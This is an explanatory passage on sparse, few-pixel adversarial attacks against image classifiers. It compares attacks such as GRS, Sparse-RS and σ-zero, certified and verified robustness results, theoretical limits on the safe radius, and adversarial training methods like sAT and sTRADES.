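GRS, the attack introduced in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines the gradient with random search. It uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels to swap, but accepts a swap only if it moves the network's actual output closer to a mistake.

GRS needs this precaution because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and these attacks change pixels over their full range. On 17 image networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was between −0.29 and 0.28. The sign of the gradient was more reliable, so GRS uses it to choose the new pixel's colour. When GRS accepted every suggested swap, between 9 and 29 percentage points more images survived the attack.

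The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that four networks still classified correctly when each attack could change 20 pixels. sPGD is a gradient attack that accepts every step, and its column gives the better of two versions. The last column counts an image only if it survived sPGD, Sparse-RS and GRS.

| Network trained against | σ-zero | sPGD | Sparse-RS | GRS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
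| L∞ changes | 23.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| L2 changes | 35.4% | 15.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Few-pixel changes (sAT) | 78.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Few-pixel changes (sTRADES) | 85.8% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

Before GRS, researchers usually ran sPGD and Sparse-RS together, because each fails on different networks. GRS was significantly stronger than this combination in eight of 18 tests and significantly weaker in one, and it used less than half the computation. But the last column is always lower than the GRS column, so even the strongest attack misses some adversarial examples.

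σ-zero does poorly here, although Cinà and colleagues found it better than sPGD and Sparse-RS in most of their tests. They counted channels and allowed 1,000 steps, while this comparison counts pixels and allows 10,000. An attack that counts channels gains nothing from the two free channels of a pixel it has already changed.

On grey images the two counts are the same, and σ-zero is competitive with Sparse-RS. With 24 pixels, σ-zero fooled two MNIST networks on 83.7% and 98.1% of the images, while Sparse-RS fooled them on 79.5% and 98.9%. σ-zero's performance here matters for the next comparison, because Deng and colleagues used it to find attacks on grey images.

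### Attacked, proved and undecided

The next table shows Deng and colleagues' results for the images that the networks classified correctly. An image is undecided if σ-zero found no attack and FocusBranch found no proof within the time limit. The last four rows give totals for all 11 networks.

| Network | t | Known attack | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 512 neurons | 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 |
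| MNIST, fully connected, 512 neurons | 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 5 | 32 | 32 | 22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 6 | 39 | 4 | 43 |
| All 11 | 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| All 11 | 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| All 11 | 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| All 11 | 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

At t = 3, FocusBranch proved that every image σ-zero had failed to attack was robust, so σ-zero had missed no vulnerable images. This is much better evidence that the attack is reliable than a comparison with other attacks, which may all miss the same images.

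The median maximum safe radius of the fully connected network in the table is exactly 5. The network classified all 100 images correctly. Of these, 52 have proofs at t = 5, so their radius is at least 5, and 54 have known attacks at t = 6, so their radius is at most 5.

For the Fashion-MNIST network, the result at t = 6 looks much worse, with only four proofs and many images whose radius remains uncertain. The median radius is still known to lie between 4 and 5, if we count misclassified images as having no safe radius. It is at least 4 because 54 of the 100 images have proofs at t = 4, and at most 5 because 39 have known attacks at t = 6 and the network misclassifies another 14.

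Most undecided images are probably robust, at least at t = 5. CoVerD with the top-t bound had failed to prove robustness for 365 of the 740 images without a known attack. FocusBranch proved it for at least 266 of those 365, so in most cases CoVerD had been too slow and σ-zero had not missed an attack. We can't be as confident at t = 6, where the remaining images are those that FocusBranch also failed to prove robust.

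### Eight pixels against 31

The gap is much larger for the smoothed MNIST classifier of Levine and Feizi. Its median certificate is 8 pixels, while the Pointwise attack, a black-box method, needed a median of 31. Levine and Feizi ran the attack on 275 images and kept the best of ten attempts on each. The same attack needed a median of 9 pixels on an ordinary convolutional network and 22 on the strongest earlier defence.

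One possible cause of the gap is a loose proof. The ablation proof assumes that an attacker can stop the base network from choosing the winning class on any copy that shows a changed pixel. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the copies show at least one. But these copies show on average only about two changed pixels among 45, and the base network may well label many of them correctly. The proof cannot account for this, so its certificates for this classifier stop at 11 pixels.

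The other possible cause is a weak attack. Levine and Feizi chose a black-box method partly because the vote has no gradient and partly because they could compare the results directly with published results for other defences. A single attack can make a network look more robust than it is. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the sAT network classified 75.0% of the images correctly under sPGD but only 35.2% under Sparse-RS. A better search might need far fewer than 31 pixels, although Levine and Feizi made the attack's task slightly easier by counting an abstention as a success.

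Both causes probably contribute, but we cannot determine from the two medians alone which matters more. Sparse-RS would be a useful further test, since it requires only the classifier's votes.

### A limit based on the number of classes

Better proofs can raise the guaranteed radius only up to the true safe radius, which the number of classes may limit. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that for a network with m classes, changing about m features should be enough to make the network assign any input to any class.

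Shamir and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network is linear near almost every input. If the network has m classes and we pick m features, we can usually find small changes to those features that move all the class scores in whatever direction we want, because finding them means solving m linear equations with m unknowns. They take an image x and an image y from another class, and record how the scores change along the straight line from x to y. Then they start again from x and adjust only the chosen features, a little at a time, so that the scores follow the same path.

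The final image has exactly the same scores as y but differs from x in only about m features. The argument depends on Hamming distance, which does not grow when the same features change repeatedly, whereas L2 distance could grow with every step. In an experiment on MNIST, changing the same 11 pixels could make the network classify a digit as any of the other nine with high confidence.

However, the argument lets features take any real value, and Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to images. Limiting the features' range can greatly increase the maximum safe radius. Suppose the margin is 5 − 0.01x₁ − … − 0.01xₙ and all features start at 0. If x₁ can take any value, setting it to 501 flips the prediction, so the maximum safe radius is 0. If the features must stay between 0 and 1, each change lowers the margin by at most 0.01, and the classifier withstands 499 changes.

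The number of classes is also a poor guide to how many values an ordinary attack must change. An attacker only needs one other class to score higher than the original class, which is much easier than copying all of another image's scores. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but σ-zero's median attacks on it changed at most 23 values.

### A limit based on the number of pixels

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a limit on robustness that holds for every classifier, even when each changed feature must stay within its allowed range. They assume that the features are statistically independent (a product distribution). If a classifier errs on a fixed share of inputs, however small, nearly every input can be turned into a misclassified one by changing at most a constant multiple of √n of its n features.

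The reason is a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Consider how many features we must change to turn an input into one that the classifier gets wrong. Changing one feature alters this number by at most 1. When many independent features each have such a limited effect, their effects largely cancel out, and the number stays close to its average for nearly all inputs. But it is 0 for every input that the classifier already gets wrong, so the average cannot be large. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

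average number of changes ≤ √(n · ln(1/p)/2),

where p is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

For 784 features and an error rate of 1%, the average distance to a mistake is at most 42 changes, and 99% of inputs are within 85 changes of one. A 224 by 224 photograph has 64 times as many pixels, but these limits are only eight times as large.

A mistake here means a wrong label for the altered input, whose true class may differ from the original's. The maximum safe radius depends only on whether the label changes, but the same reasoning applies to it. If a classifier gives each of ten labels to a tenth of the inputs, at least half the inputs with any given label are within 41 changes of an input with a different label.

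Natural images do not meet the independence assumption, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. This dependence can allow a much larger safe radius. In the extreme case where every image is either entirely black or entirely white, a classifier that goes by the majority of the 784 pixels withstands any 391 changes.

Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real image distributions are concentrated. They suggest that the result might apply to real images if a smooth function generates them from independent hidden variables. But changing one hidden variable could slightly alter every pixel, so this argument would not show that changing a few pixels is enough.

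For product distributions, an attacker does not need unlimited computing power. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a polynomial-time attack, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) develops such attacks further.

Even if the limit did apply to images, it would not explain why current networks are so fragile. σ-zero's median attacks changed only nine and 16 pixels on two MNIST networks, even though the networks had been trained to resist L2 and L∞ attacks. The largest median certificate for MNIST, from Pal and colleagues' Box-NN, is at most 13. All three numbers are well below 41, so the theory leaves considerable room for improvement.

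### Training against few-pixel attacks

The most direct way to raise the safe radius is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Training against other kinds of change helps little. Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 changes were correct on only 3.1% to 11.8% of images after GRS changed 20 pixels.

sAT and sTRADES train directly against sPGD. sTRADES also encourages the network to give similar predictions for the original and the altered image. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, report that sTRADES labelled 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 61.7% after sPGD and Sparse-RS had changed up to 20 pixels. With softer training labels and added noise, the second figure rose to 65.5%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell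 to 82.2%.

These methods are slow because they run 20 attack steps for every training update. Training with one step instead can fail completely. One network trained this way correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but 0.0% of those altered by the stronger attacks. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that the one-step attack picks poor pixel locations and the network learns to handle only those.

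Training against few-pixel attacks is also less stable than training for other distances. After a small update to the network's weights, the worst 20 pixels to change may be completely different, so the direction of the next update can change abruptly. By contrast, any two versions of an image altered by L∞ changes of up to 8/255 are close together. Zhong and colleagues found that even when the attack could change only one pixel, the training loss was rougher than for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

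Softer labels, which smooth the loss, made one-step training work when combined with added noise and a loss that also rewards accuracy on unaltered images. The resulting network was 63.0% accurate under attack and took 50 minutes to train instead of more than five hours. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained with sAT was 86.2% accurate on unaltered images and 61.2% accurate when attacks could change 200 pixels.

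All the accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a better attack can lower them. In the 2026 tests, adding GRS to the earlier attacks lowered the accuracy of sTRADES from 61.3% to 56.3% and that of sAT from 35.2% to 31.9%. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble guarantees 41.6% accuracy against any 24 changes, which is higher than sAT's accuracy against known attacks with only 20. But sAT labels 84.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 62.4% for the ensemble with the largest median certificate. The GRS tests did not include the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained with softer labels, so adding GRS may lower their reported accuracy too.
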